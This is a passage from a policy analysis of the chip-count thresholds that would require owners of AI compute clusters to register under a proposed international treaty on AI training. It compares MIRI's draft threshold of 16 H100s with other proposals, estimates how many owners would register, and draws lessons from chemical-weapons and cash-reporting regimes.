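| Scher and colleagues, prohibition | 16 H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibition | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, lower limits | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 230 days |
| *Keep the Future Human*, upper limits | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 230 days |
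| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 10²⁰ operations per second | 10²⁶ operations | 23 days |

The table's times for MIRI's draft are twice those its drafters give because the draft states the speed of 16 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the other speeds are also 16-bit figures, a violator training in 8-bit could halve all the times in the table.

Apart from MIRI's, the times differ by exact factors of ten. Dividing the training limit by the speed gives 10⁸ seconds for *A Narrow Path*, 10⁷ for *Keep the Future Human* and 10⁶ for the executive order. All three use round powers of ten, so figures such as six years or 230 days are not evidence of a considered judgement about how long verifiers need. Aguirre does work out a time in a footnote in *How to not build AGI*, where he puts his lower training limit at several months of computing for a cluster at his lower speed limit. He equates that speed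 to about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s running a model. A B200 is only 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so he must be counting the B200 at a lower precision.

Much of the spread comes from comparing rules with different purposes. The executive order prohibited no training, so its threshold did not have to delay a breach. The threshold picked out owners whose clusters could train a reportable model in 23 days or less. That is reasonable for a reporting rule meant to reach only a handful of companies, but it would be far too loose as the only protection for a prohibition. As Fenwick read one section of the order, its test for models applied only to training on a cluster of the stated size, so a company with half as many chips could have trained the same model in 46 days without meeting the test. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report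 large compute* pointed out that the order also did not make clear which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed.

Aguirre instead wants reports so that regulators can apply the caps and developers of smaller models can avoid the strictest liability rules. His plan would require developers to report the computation used to train and run any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, starting with quarterly good-faith estimates. This reporting has to cover many models far below the cap. His upper limit on how fast an AI may run serves a separate purpose.

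The plans can also be compared by how long their largest unlicensed clusters would need to reach prohibited training. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the lower limit in *A Narrow Path*, a cluster would take about 630 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The time is 63 years at Aguirre's lower limit and four years with MIRI's 16 chips. By this measure, MIRI's plan is the loosest of the three, although it has the smallest cluster size. Under the two-year rule, *A Narrow Path* could leave clusters of 16,000 H100s unlicensed, but it requires licences from about 100. The lower threshold is evidently meant to allow oversight of training well below the level the plan would prohibit.

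MIRI's threshold does little to enforce the draft's requirement for approval, since 16 H100s can do enough training in a week to need it. The drafters accept this because they think training on that scale with 2025 algorithms is probably harmless.

### MIRI's other reasons for 16

Scher and colleagues give further reasons for a threshold of 16. Very few individuals own that many H100s, and a few old games consoles would not reach the threshold. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. They think verifiers could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search may become quite difficult. They expect even 16 to be challenging, and say they chose it partly because lower thresholds would be harder still to enforce.

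A higher threshold spares more hobbyists and gives verifiers larger clusters to look for. These are reasons not to go below 16 H100s, but they favor 64 or 160 even more. The only reasons for a lower threshold are the training arithmetic and the drafters' judgement that anything people could train on 16 H100s in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk. That judgement assumes that the treaty's separate ban on AI research holds. The drafters also leave open lowering the threshold to 8 later, although that would be difficult to enforce.

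MIRI acknowledges that higher limits are easier to monitor, because 100,000 chips and a 10²⁶ FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a 10²⁴ FLOP run. But it decided not to give this advantage much weight.

### Why MIRI caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP

If the cap largely determines the threshold, the case for a threshold of 16 chips is only as strong as the case for a cap of 10²⁴. MIRI would rather limit what an AI can do than the computation used to train it. But developers can estimate the computation before training, whereas they learn what a model can do only afterward, when it may be too late to contain the model.

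Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, and MIRI does not claim to. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate the computation used in training to a model's error in predicting text, but MIRI sees two obstacles to using them here. There is no known way to infer dangerous abilities from a lower prediction error, and the laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both have been improving quickly.

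MIRI proposes a limit below the amount of compute developers have already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed cap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. When MIRI set out its reasoning, it did not consider existing models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes of AI speeding up AI development inside the companies. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right decision is to brake hard.

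The cap also includes a margin for delay. MIRI assumed that a treaty would take one or two years to come into effect, and that by then better algorithms would let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model.

This argument for caution doesn't single out 10²⁴. It would also support 3 × 10²³ or 3 × 10²⁴, which would give two-year thresholds of about 5 and 48 chips. MIRI says it isn't committed to 10²⁴, and that adopting it would be a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence within that limit using the algorithms and data available when the treaty began.

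The cap is also far below the thresholds in existing law. A commenter on MIRI's post compared it with the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and California's threshold of 10²⁶ for "frontier" models, and expected the gap to provoke political resistance. Both laws place duties on developers but let them train larger models, so drafters could not use either threshold as the cap in the formula.

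### The argument for 64

After MIRI published the draft, a reader objected online that 16 chips was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The reader calculated that 16 H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would need 1,981 years to do that much computation, far longer than anyone expects the ban to last. The reader argued that a treaty could safely allow smaller runs, since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe.

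The reader proposed that reaching the frontier on unregistered chips should take about 50 years, and allowed for algorithms becoming ten times more efficient, which reduces the computation needed to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by the output of one H100 over 50 years gives about 63 chips, which the reader put at 64.

MIRI replied that the two conclusions differed largely because of the gap between a cap of 10²⁴ and a frontier of 5 × 10²⁶. It added that the reader should have assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of each chip. With that correction alone, the reader's method gives 32 chips.

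A threshold of 64 chips is only four times MIRI's, but the disagreement is larger than that ratio suggests. The table replaces MIRI's assumptions with the reader's, one at a time.

| Change | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|
| MIRI's assumptions | 16 |
| Raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 |
| Assume 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit | 1,600 |
| Make a breach take 50 years instead of two | 64 |

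The reader would allow 50 times as much training as MIRI but wants a breach to take 25 times as long, and these differences nearly cancel out in the chip threshold. If MIRI kept its own cap but adopted the 50-year wait, its threshold would fall below a single H100. If the reader accepted a two-year wait, the threshold would be in the hundreds or more. A threshold of 64 H100s is also defensible under MIRI's cap if one accepts that 64 H100s could pass the cap in six months.

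They differ mainly on whether the safety of past training runs is good evidence about future runs of the same size. MIRI accepted the reader's starting point that the models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. But a tenfold gain in efficiency is a small allowance for a 50-year ban. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, and at that rate algorithms would become ten times more efficient in about two years unless the ban on research slowed progress.

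## Who would have to register at each threshold?

A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would require perhaps 10 to 25 organisations to register, while a threshold of 16 would require thousands, possibly tens of thousands, to do so. The first estimate is fairly reliable because very large data centres are hard to miss and their owners tend to publicise them. The estimates for the lower thresholds depend on guesses about how the world's chips are distributed, because nobody has counted the small clusters.

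| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Likely registrants in 2026 | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10–25 | Named sites | Fairly firm |
| 10,000 | 50–200 | Named owners and total chip sales | Right to within a factor of two or three |
| 1,000 | 300–2,000 | Partial lists and total chip sales | Weak |
| 100 | 1,000–10,000 | Assumptions about cluster sizes | Very weak |
| 16 | 5,000–50,000 | Assumptions about cluster sizes | A guess at the order of magnitude |

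These are counts of owners. Google would register once at any of these thresholds but declare many clusters, so at the higher thresholds inspectors would have far more sites to visit than there are registrants. The ratio of sites to registrants would be lower at the lower thresholds, since most small owners probably have a single cluster.

### The chip stock and its owners

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and prices. In mid-2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited its data for a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. But Epoch AI describes the 20.2 million as H100-equivalents sold through the end of 2025, so the number of physical chips is different.

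Seven companies own the 15.7 million, which is nearly 80% of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71%, or about 14.3 million, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google alone at around 25%. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had about 852,000 at the end of 2025, and that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000.

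That leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the choice of threshold mostly affects whether their owners would have to register. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to everyone else. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the second group, but it thinks smaller AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds, are probably the most important part. There are at least dozens of neoclouds. Other owners include businesses that want more control or privacy than a cloud offers, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Nvidia made about 15% of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own.

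The 3.36 million is the least reliable number here, and it matters most for a low threshold. Epoch AI calculates it by subtracting the large owners' chips from total sales, so every error in the other figures ends up in it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, and removed about a million H100-equivalents from the "Other" category.

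Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Those chips are probably among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that seem to belong to small owners outside China. If so, up to half of that compute may be inside China, held by people with an obvious reason not to register it.

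The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that world AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and that the big five's share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. At that growth rate, everyone outside the big five had about six times as much compute at the end of those 21 months as at the start, despite their smaller share.

### Who has 100,000 or 10,000

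Until September 2024, no site on Epoch AI's list of large data centres had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. By mid-June 2026, the list had about 25 that large. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Alibaba and the cloud company Fluidstack own nearly all of them. One, in Malaysia, has no named owner. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at about this level in 2023, when probably no one would have had to report.

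Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a borderline case. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, is the largest in the world and has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger has about 103,000. The number format the inspectors used could determine whether Huawei had to register it.

By September 2026, Epoch AI's list covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It covers the United States better than other countries. There may be dozens more sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, but most of them must belong to the seven largest owners, because all other owners together have 4.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 45 such sites. The number of owners is therefore much more certain than the number of sites.

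By the same arithmetic, owners outside the seven largest had enough chips at the end of 2025 for at most about 450 clusters of 10,000, and only if none of those chips were in smaller clusters. A realistic figure is well below that. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which lists clusters of Nvidia chips with a source for each, names about a dozen smaller owners above 10,000. They include the cloud companies Voltage Park and Lambda, and Firebird, which opened a site in Armenia with 6,144 B200s in August 2026.

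### Counts of data centres in general

In 2023, before most of today's AI sites existed, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim surveyed the whole data-centre industry. Their estimates, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, were 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents with current chips) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (about 100 H100-equivalents). They gave no figure for 1 megawatt (about 1,000 H100-equivalents), so their estimates show only that the number was between 1,325 and 30,000.

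These figures don't measure how many owners would have to register. Most of the buildings hosted websites, company databases and other ordinary computing, and had few AI chips or none. The survey also probably missed many data centres in China and many that companies run for themselves. And a cluster of 16 chips needs about 20 kilowatts, a fifth of the smallest size Pilz and Heim counted, so even a complete survey with that minimum size would leave it out.

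### Why public lists miss small clusters

Epoch AI also kept a database of GPU clusters, with over 500 entries, but it included only clusters with at least 1% of the performance of the largest one known when they started running. For clusters built after 2024, the minimum is 1,000 H100s, so even one with 60 times the capacity of MIRI's 16 chips is left out. The rule makes sense for research on frontier AI, but it means treaty drafters can't use the database to find out who would have to register at a low threshold.

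Even above that minimum, Epoch AI thought the database covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch has since stopped maintaining the database and recommends its list of much larger sites instead.

The way researchers build these lists also favours big machines. Epoch AI searched news articles, press releases, academic papers and published rankings, which usually cover a company's billion-dollar chip purchase but not a biology department's purchase of two servers. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) points out that national supercomputers are easy to count because their operators publish exact figures, while figures for the much larger private fleets are mostly estimates.

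### Named clusters on the scale

The clusters below come from the Compute Index, which runs to October 2026. Each B200 or B300 counts as 2.3 H100s, each chip in a GB300 rack as 2.5, and each A100 as 0.32. Each GH200 counts as one H100 because it combines an H100-class accelerator with a processor.

| Cluster and owner | Chips | H100-equivalents | Highest threshold exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadi, Australia's national computing centre (A100s only) | 16 A100 | 5 | None |
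| Delta, University of Illinois | 440 A100 | 140 | 100 |
| ASPIRE 2A+, Singapore's national computing centre | 320 H100 | 320 | 100 |
| DeltaAI, University of Illinois | 608 GH200 | 610 | 100 |
| WhiteFiber, small cloud company | 384 B200 | 880 | 100 |
| HIVE, former cryptocurrency miner, in Manitoba | 504 B200 | 1,150 | 1,000 |
| LillyPod, the drug company Eli Lilly | 1,016 B300 | 2,300 | 1,000 |
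| Roche, drug company | 2,176 Blackwell chips | 5,000 | 1,000, if most are at one or two sites |
| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | 1,000 |
| Jane Street, trading firm | 4,032 GB300 | 10,000 | 10,000, narrowly |
| JUPITER, Jülich research centre | 23,536 GH200 | 23,500 | 10,000 |

Raising the threshold from 16 to 100 chips would exempt none of these machines. Most publicly known university clusters are shared facilities with hundreds or thousands of chips, and only a threshold of 1,000 or more would begin to exempt them. A threshold of 10,000 would exempt nearly all academic computing, along with the drug companies. Jane Street might still have to register alongside Google and SpaceX, which is perhaps reasonable for a firm with 56 racks of Nvidia's newest chips.

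The table also has a gap, because no cluster in the index with a published chip count falls between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Whether 16 is too low depends on who owns clusters in that range, and there is almost no public evidence about that. MIRI's remark that 16 H100s is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many laboratories are that well funded.

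Academic papers offer indirect evidence of who would have to register, because authors often name the chips they used. Air Street Press projects about 15,300 mentions of the A100 in papers published in 2026, 9,800 of the H100 and H200, and 6,600 of the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. By Nvidia's specifications, a 4090 has about a third of the speed of an H100, so a laboratory would need 48 of them in one place to exceed the speed limit. Groups that work with a few gaming cards would not have to register. Users of the A100, the chip mentioned most, would have to register with fewer chips, because 17 of the 80 GB version are enough to exceed the memory limit. Mentions don't measure how many chips a group has, though, and many authors will have used a shared or rented machine.

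### Start-ups, banks and hospitals

Start-ups mostly rent their chips. The Compute Index lists Sarvam, an Indian AI company, as a customer for 4,096 H100s owned by the cloud company Yotta, and South Korea's Upstage as renting about 500 B200s from SK Telecom. In each case the cloud provider, which is likely to be over the threshold already, would have to register the chips, not the start-up. Both start-ups could still expect inspectors to watch their work on those chips.

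OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would be most important for a treaty on AI training to restrain, own few of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent most of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. A register of owners would list a drug company in Indianapolis but might contain little about OpenAI. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, and the owners can tell them, so this isn't a flaw in the register. But inspectors would learn little from the register alone about who is training what.

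The choice of threshold affects small cloud companies more than other businesses. WhiteFiber and HIVE, both public companies, have main B200 clusters of roughly 900 and 1,150 H100-equivalents, respectively. At a threshold of 1,000, only HIVE would have to register. At 16 or 100, both would, as would practically every company that rents out AI chips, because a cloud with fewer than 100 H100s would have trouble attracting customers.

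There is very little information on banks and hospitals. The index lists none, and its closest entry to a bank is Jane Street, which trades with its own money. Epoch AI says businesses buy their own chips to keep control over private data, and banks and hospitals share that motive. A hospital that wants to analyse scans without sending them to a cloud might buy one eight-chip server. Under MIRI's threshold, it would have to register the server if the chips were B200s but not if they were H100s.

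### Estimating the small clusters

Since nobody has counted small clusters, the only way to estimate their number is to guess what share of the world's compute they hold. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or about a million, were in clusters averaging 100 each. There would then be roughly 10,000 small clusters. If the share were 2%, there would be about 4,000, and if the share stayed at 5% but the average cluster had only 50, there would be about 20,000.

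The 5% figure equals about 30% of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that belong to unlisted owners outside China. Neoclouds may hold more than half of that 3.36 million, and their clusters are mostly larger, so 5% is possible but probably not a low estimate. A finer breakdown gives a similar answer. The next table divides up the 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the seven largest owners, using assumed shares and average sizes.

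| Cluster size | Assumed share of the 4.5 million | Assumed average size | Resulting clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 50% | 30,000 | 75 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 25% | 3,000 | 370 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 15% | 300 | 2,200 |
| 16 to 100 | 10% | 40 | 11,000 |

If each cluster has a different owner, and the seven largest companies also register, these assumptions give about 80 registrants at a threshold of 10,000 chips, 460 at 1,000, 2,700 at 100 and 14,000 at 16. The ranges at the start of the section are wider because the shares could easily be wrong, and to allow for growth since the end of 2025.

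Most of the registrants come from the bottom row, which contains about 2% of the world's AI compute. On these assumptions, lowering the threshold from 100 chips to 16 would multiply the number of registrants by five. Whether covering that 2% is worth the extra registrations depends on what somebody could do with it. It amounts to about 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than any single site had until December 2025.

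The exact threshold also matters, because a single B200 server, at about 18 H100-equivalents, is just over MIRI's limit. If 1% of the world's compute were in such single servers, their owners would account for about 11,000 registrants. A threshold of 20 H100-equivalents, with the memory limit raised to match, would exempt all of them. Drafters who want a short register could gain more by checking their threshold against Nvidia's product list than by debating whether to set it at 16 or 32.

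### What it would cost a laboratory with two servers

A university laboratory with two eight-chip H200 servers would have to register because of the MIRI draft's memory limit. Nobody has measured what registration would cost such a laboratory, so the figures here are rough estimates based on the duties the draft would impose.

The paperwork is a small part of the burden. If the first declaration took three working days and each quarterly update took one, the first year's filings would take about a week. The university would also need somebody who understood the rules, but one person could do this for every department. The work would be annoying, but no more so than chemical inventories and ethics forms.

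Delay would be a larger burden when a chip failed. Returning a faulty chip to the manufacturer is a transfer, so it would need 14 days' notice and approval. If the fault disabled a whole server for those two weeks, the laboratory would lose half its computing for that time, or about 2% of its computing for the year. That is tolerable if approval comes on the fourteenth day, but an agency with 14,000 registrants and a backlog might take much longer, and a doctoral student with a thesis deadline would have no way to speed it up.

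The harm from lost confidentiality is harder to estimate. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a laboratory's code or data, but monitoring could mean that they re-run a sample of its work, for which they need both. Researchers who plan to publish anyway may not mind much, except about being scooped. But a medical group may hold patient records that it has promised not to share, and some laboratories work under contract for companies that would object to foreign inspectors reading their code. That concern is plausible because a treaty led by the United States and China would presumably send inspectors from each country to the other.

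Inspecting small sites would also require a large staff. If two inspectors each spent two days a year, including travel, on each of 10,000 sites, the work would take 40,000 working days, or about 200 full-time inspectors. Every site would still be unobserved for more than 360 days a year. Continuous monitoring of thousands of machine rooms would need far more people, or cameras and sensors in every room. An agency with this workload would probably use its power to order small clusters moved, so the main burden on the two-server laboratory would likely be relocation.

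If a data centre charged $200 a month per kilowatt to host the servers' 20 kilowatts, the laboratory would pay $48,000 a year, around a tenth of what 16 H100s cost in 2025. Moving the servers would save on electricity and cooling at the laboratory's own site, but universities often pay those bills centrally, so the laboratory might see none of the savings. It might also have to wait, because states may first have to build more data-centre capacity to hold the chips, according to the notes to the early treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website. Under the same text, states should avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers. Doing so would break up many university machine rooms, but according to the notes it isn't strictly necessary.

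Relocation need not be permanent. The notes suggest that after two to five years of development, security features built into chips might let inspectors monitor them remotely, wherever they are. The drafters knew of little progress on this when they wrote, and a laboratory would be unwise to rely on it.

### Open research and remote access

Academics could object that a low threshold puts the heaviest burden on the people who do the least dangerous work. Google could easily absorb a week of paperwork and $48,000 a year, but in a small research group that money might fund a student. Universities also train researchers and check companies' claims about their own models, including claims about safety. If owning even two servers becomes harder, some groups will stop buying them, and independent research will depend more on the companies it is supposed to check.

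The drafters reply that owners would keep remote access to their chips. This is convincing for a lot of academic work. Researchers who use Isambard-AI or DeltaAI already send jobs to a machine in another building, often another city, and hardly think about it. A group that trains language models on public text would notice little difference after its servers moved, apart from the hosting bill, which a treaty could require governments to pay.

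The case for remote access is weaker when the chips have to be near data, instruments or researchers. A laboratory with 100 terabytes of microscope images would need 22 hours to send them over a 10 Gbit/s connection at full speed, and more than nine days at 1 Gbit/s. Some experiments use AI to steer an instrument while it is running and can't wait for a distant server to respond. Researchers who study the hardware itself, by measuring its power use or testing its security, need physical access to it. Remote access also doesn't solve the confidentiality problem at all, because the purpose of moving the chips is to let inspectors see how the chips are being used.

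A narrow exemption from relocation could cover such cases, with the laboratory still registered and open to occasional visits. But the exemption would attract anyone who wanted to keep chips away from continuous monitoring, and inspectors would have to judge whether a laboratory really needed 16 H200s beside its microscope.

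## What have other registration thresholds shown?

No government has run a register of small AI clusters, so the nearest evidence comes from reporting rules in other fields. Two have long records: the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement that governments declare chemical plants to an international agency, and the US requirement that banks report large cash transactions. The US Commerce Department's 2024 rule on AI clusters is closer in subject, but it never took effect.

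| Rule | Threshold | Volume | How much the authorities check or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule, proposed in 2024 | 10²⁰ operations per second, or a training run of 10²⁶ operations | 0 to 15 companies expected | Never in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | From 1 kg to 200 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 5,502 facilities at the end of 2024 | 200 industry inspections in 2024 |
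| US cash reports | More than $10,000 in a day | 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014–2023 | Investigators opened 5.4% through the main portal |

### The cost when only giants register

The Commerce Department expected its proposed rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. Counting chips doesn't take that long, so most of the time would presumably have gone to answering the department's other questions, which covered safety tests, cybersecurity and who held the finished models.

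Companies would have filed quarterly reports, including anything they planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. A chip register could use the same provision, because an owner who stops filing might have sold the cluster, scrapped it or moved it.

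These figures are forecasts. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, two months before the order behind it was revoked. In January 2024 the department did send a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models. That approach works when officials can name nearly every likely registrant in advance, but they could not do that for owners of two or three servers.

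The total time spent on paperwork also grows quickly as the threshold falls. If a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents covered 14,000 owners and each spent one working week a year on the paperwork, together they would spend 560,000 hours a year, more than a hundred times the department's estimate for its own rule.

### One threshold for declaring and another for inspecting

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and their closest precursors, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The treaty also covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals and could in principle switch to more dangerous ones.

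For most classes, the production threshold for inspection is higher than the threshold for declaration. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives both thresholds for Schedule 2, which vary with the chemical, and the same site gives both for Schedule 3. For other plants, FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the declaration thresholds, and *Thresholds*, a page by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), gives the inspection threshold. The facility counts are from the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the agency that carries out the inspections (OPCW, 2025).

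| Class | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Separate rules | All declared facilities | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other plants | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |
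| Total | | | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

The inspection threshold exempts half the Schedule 2 plants from routine inspection but only 26 of the 400 Schedule 3 plants, even though Schedule 3's inspection threshold (200 tonnes) is nearly seven times its declaration threshold (30 tonnes). Evidently few Schedule 3 plants produce amounts between the two. A gap between the thresholds helps owners only if many of them fall inside it. AI clusters may resemble Schedule 2 in this respect, since most owners with more than 16 H100-equivalents probably have fewer than 100.

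A plant that is open to inspection can go decades without a visit. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would inspect the average plant in the last group once every 32 years, a Schedule 2 plant every five or six years, and a Schedule 1 facility every two and a half years. Its member states set the number of inspections in the annual budget. They funded 241 a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and had recovered only to 200 by 2024.

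The OPCW's 200 industry inspections took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each, and those at ordinary plants averaged just over eight. Even at four inspector-days per small cluster, inspecting 10,000 clusters once a year would take 18 times as many inspector-days as all 200 OPCW inspections.

If 2,700 owners had to register at a threshold of 100 H100-equivalents, the register would be perhaps half as long as the OPCW's, and an agency the size of the OPCW could probably keep it and inspect a sample of the sites. If 14,000 owners had to register at a threshold of 16, the register would be at least two and a half times as long as the OPCW's. The MIRI draft would require continuous verification of every cluster above 16, which no agency does for thousands of chemical plants.

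The Schedule 2 thresholds have not changed since the treaty set them. UK government guidance (2025) still lists 1 kg, 100 kg and 1 tonne, each a tenth of the corresponding inspection threshold.

### Late and mismatched declarations

States must send the OPCW a declaration of the past year's activities by the end of March. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that sent one met the deadline. In 2026, 72 states met it, including six with nothing to declare. The OPCW (2026) describes this as comparable with the year before. So after almost three decades, a substantial minority of governments still miss a yearly deadline. The MIRI draft would require updates more often, at least every 90 days.

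A plant can still be on the register when its declaration is late. In 2024, declarations updated the entries for 99.5% of the ordinary chemical plants, but the information in the declarations was less reliable. After 108 of the 200 inspections, the OPCW recommended that the declaration include further information. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and errors in declarations led to three inspections at plants that were not subject to inspection.

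The worst figures are for trade. When one member state ships a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both report it to the OPCW, which compares the reports. In the 2023 data, the reports did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold (70%). These discrepancies involved 89 states, and it's unlikely that all of them were diverting chemicals.

A chip register that compared buyers' and sellers' reports would probably start with many innocent mismatches too. Chips should be easier to reconcile than chemicals because they come in whole numbers and often have serial numbers, while chemicals come in tonnes and mixtures. But inspectors would still need enough staff to work through the errors, or a real diversion could go unnoticed among them.

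Small registrants probably comply less than large ones, since they have fewer lawyers and less to lose if they are overlooked. The OPCW's figures cannot confirm this because they count late declarations by country, without separating a multinational's plant from a small workshop. A compute treaty that made states responsible for declarations would have the same problem unless its agency recorded which owners caused the delay.

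The European Union's energy rules for data centres illustrate a different problem, which arises in shared buildings. Operators whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kW must report each year, according to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*. That is roughly 390 H100s in eight-chip servers. In a building with rented space, though, the computers may belong to tenants. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, wants whoever runs the equipment to report its capacity directly, with a separate reporting threshold of 100 to 250 kW. This is meant to resolve confidentiality and compliance problems between operators and tenants.

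Under the MIRI draft, a landlord with ten tenants could likewise be responsible for a covered cluster without knowing what is in the tenants' locked cabinets. Governments also need time to build the systems that receive the data. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes this problem with the EU scheme, which collects information far less sensitive than a chip register would.

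Deliberate concealment by a government is a much bigger problem than honest mistakes. After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, questioning by a special OPCW team led it to amend its first declaration 20 times. The amendments added a chemical weapons production facility, four research facilities and work on six warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still open. Changing the declaration threshold for industrial plants would not have helped, because the Syrian government was hiding things it had to declare in any quantity.

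### Cash reports that nobody opens

US financial institutions must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. They filed about 167 million of these in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the Treasury's main search portal, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In fiscal 2023 alone, agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports through either the portal or their internal systems.

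The share of reports that investigators open is a poor measure of how useful the reports are, because investigators mostly used them to learn more about people they already suspected. An estimated 96% of the agencies with direct access had used the reports in the previous three years, and 47% searched them as standard practice in every investigation. Few agencies count the cases that begin with a cash report, but the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service does, and it had only about 35 a year.

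The American Bankers Association, which puts the volume at 20 million reports a year, wants the threshold raised to at least $30,000 so that banks can spend more time on real threats. America's Credit Unions (2025) complains that investigators give its members little feedback on whether their reports are useful. The agencies' answers to GAO partly support the bankers. About 90% said they could have used reports of suspicious activity instead, which banks file separately when a transaction looks wrong, and 64% thought this would have been about as efficient.

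The case against a higher threshold is that the reporting rule produces evidence even when criminals evade it. Investigators told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 rule and split up their deposits to stay below it, which banks are trained to notice. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of such splitting a year from 2019 to 2023. Splitting chip purchases could also produce evidence, but only if somebody is in a position to notice it. A bank teller sees the same customer deposit $9,000 three days in a row, whereas chip sellers may have no reason to compare their sales records.

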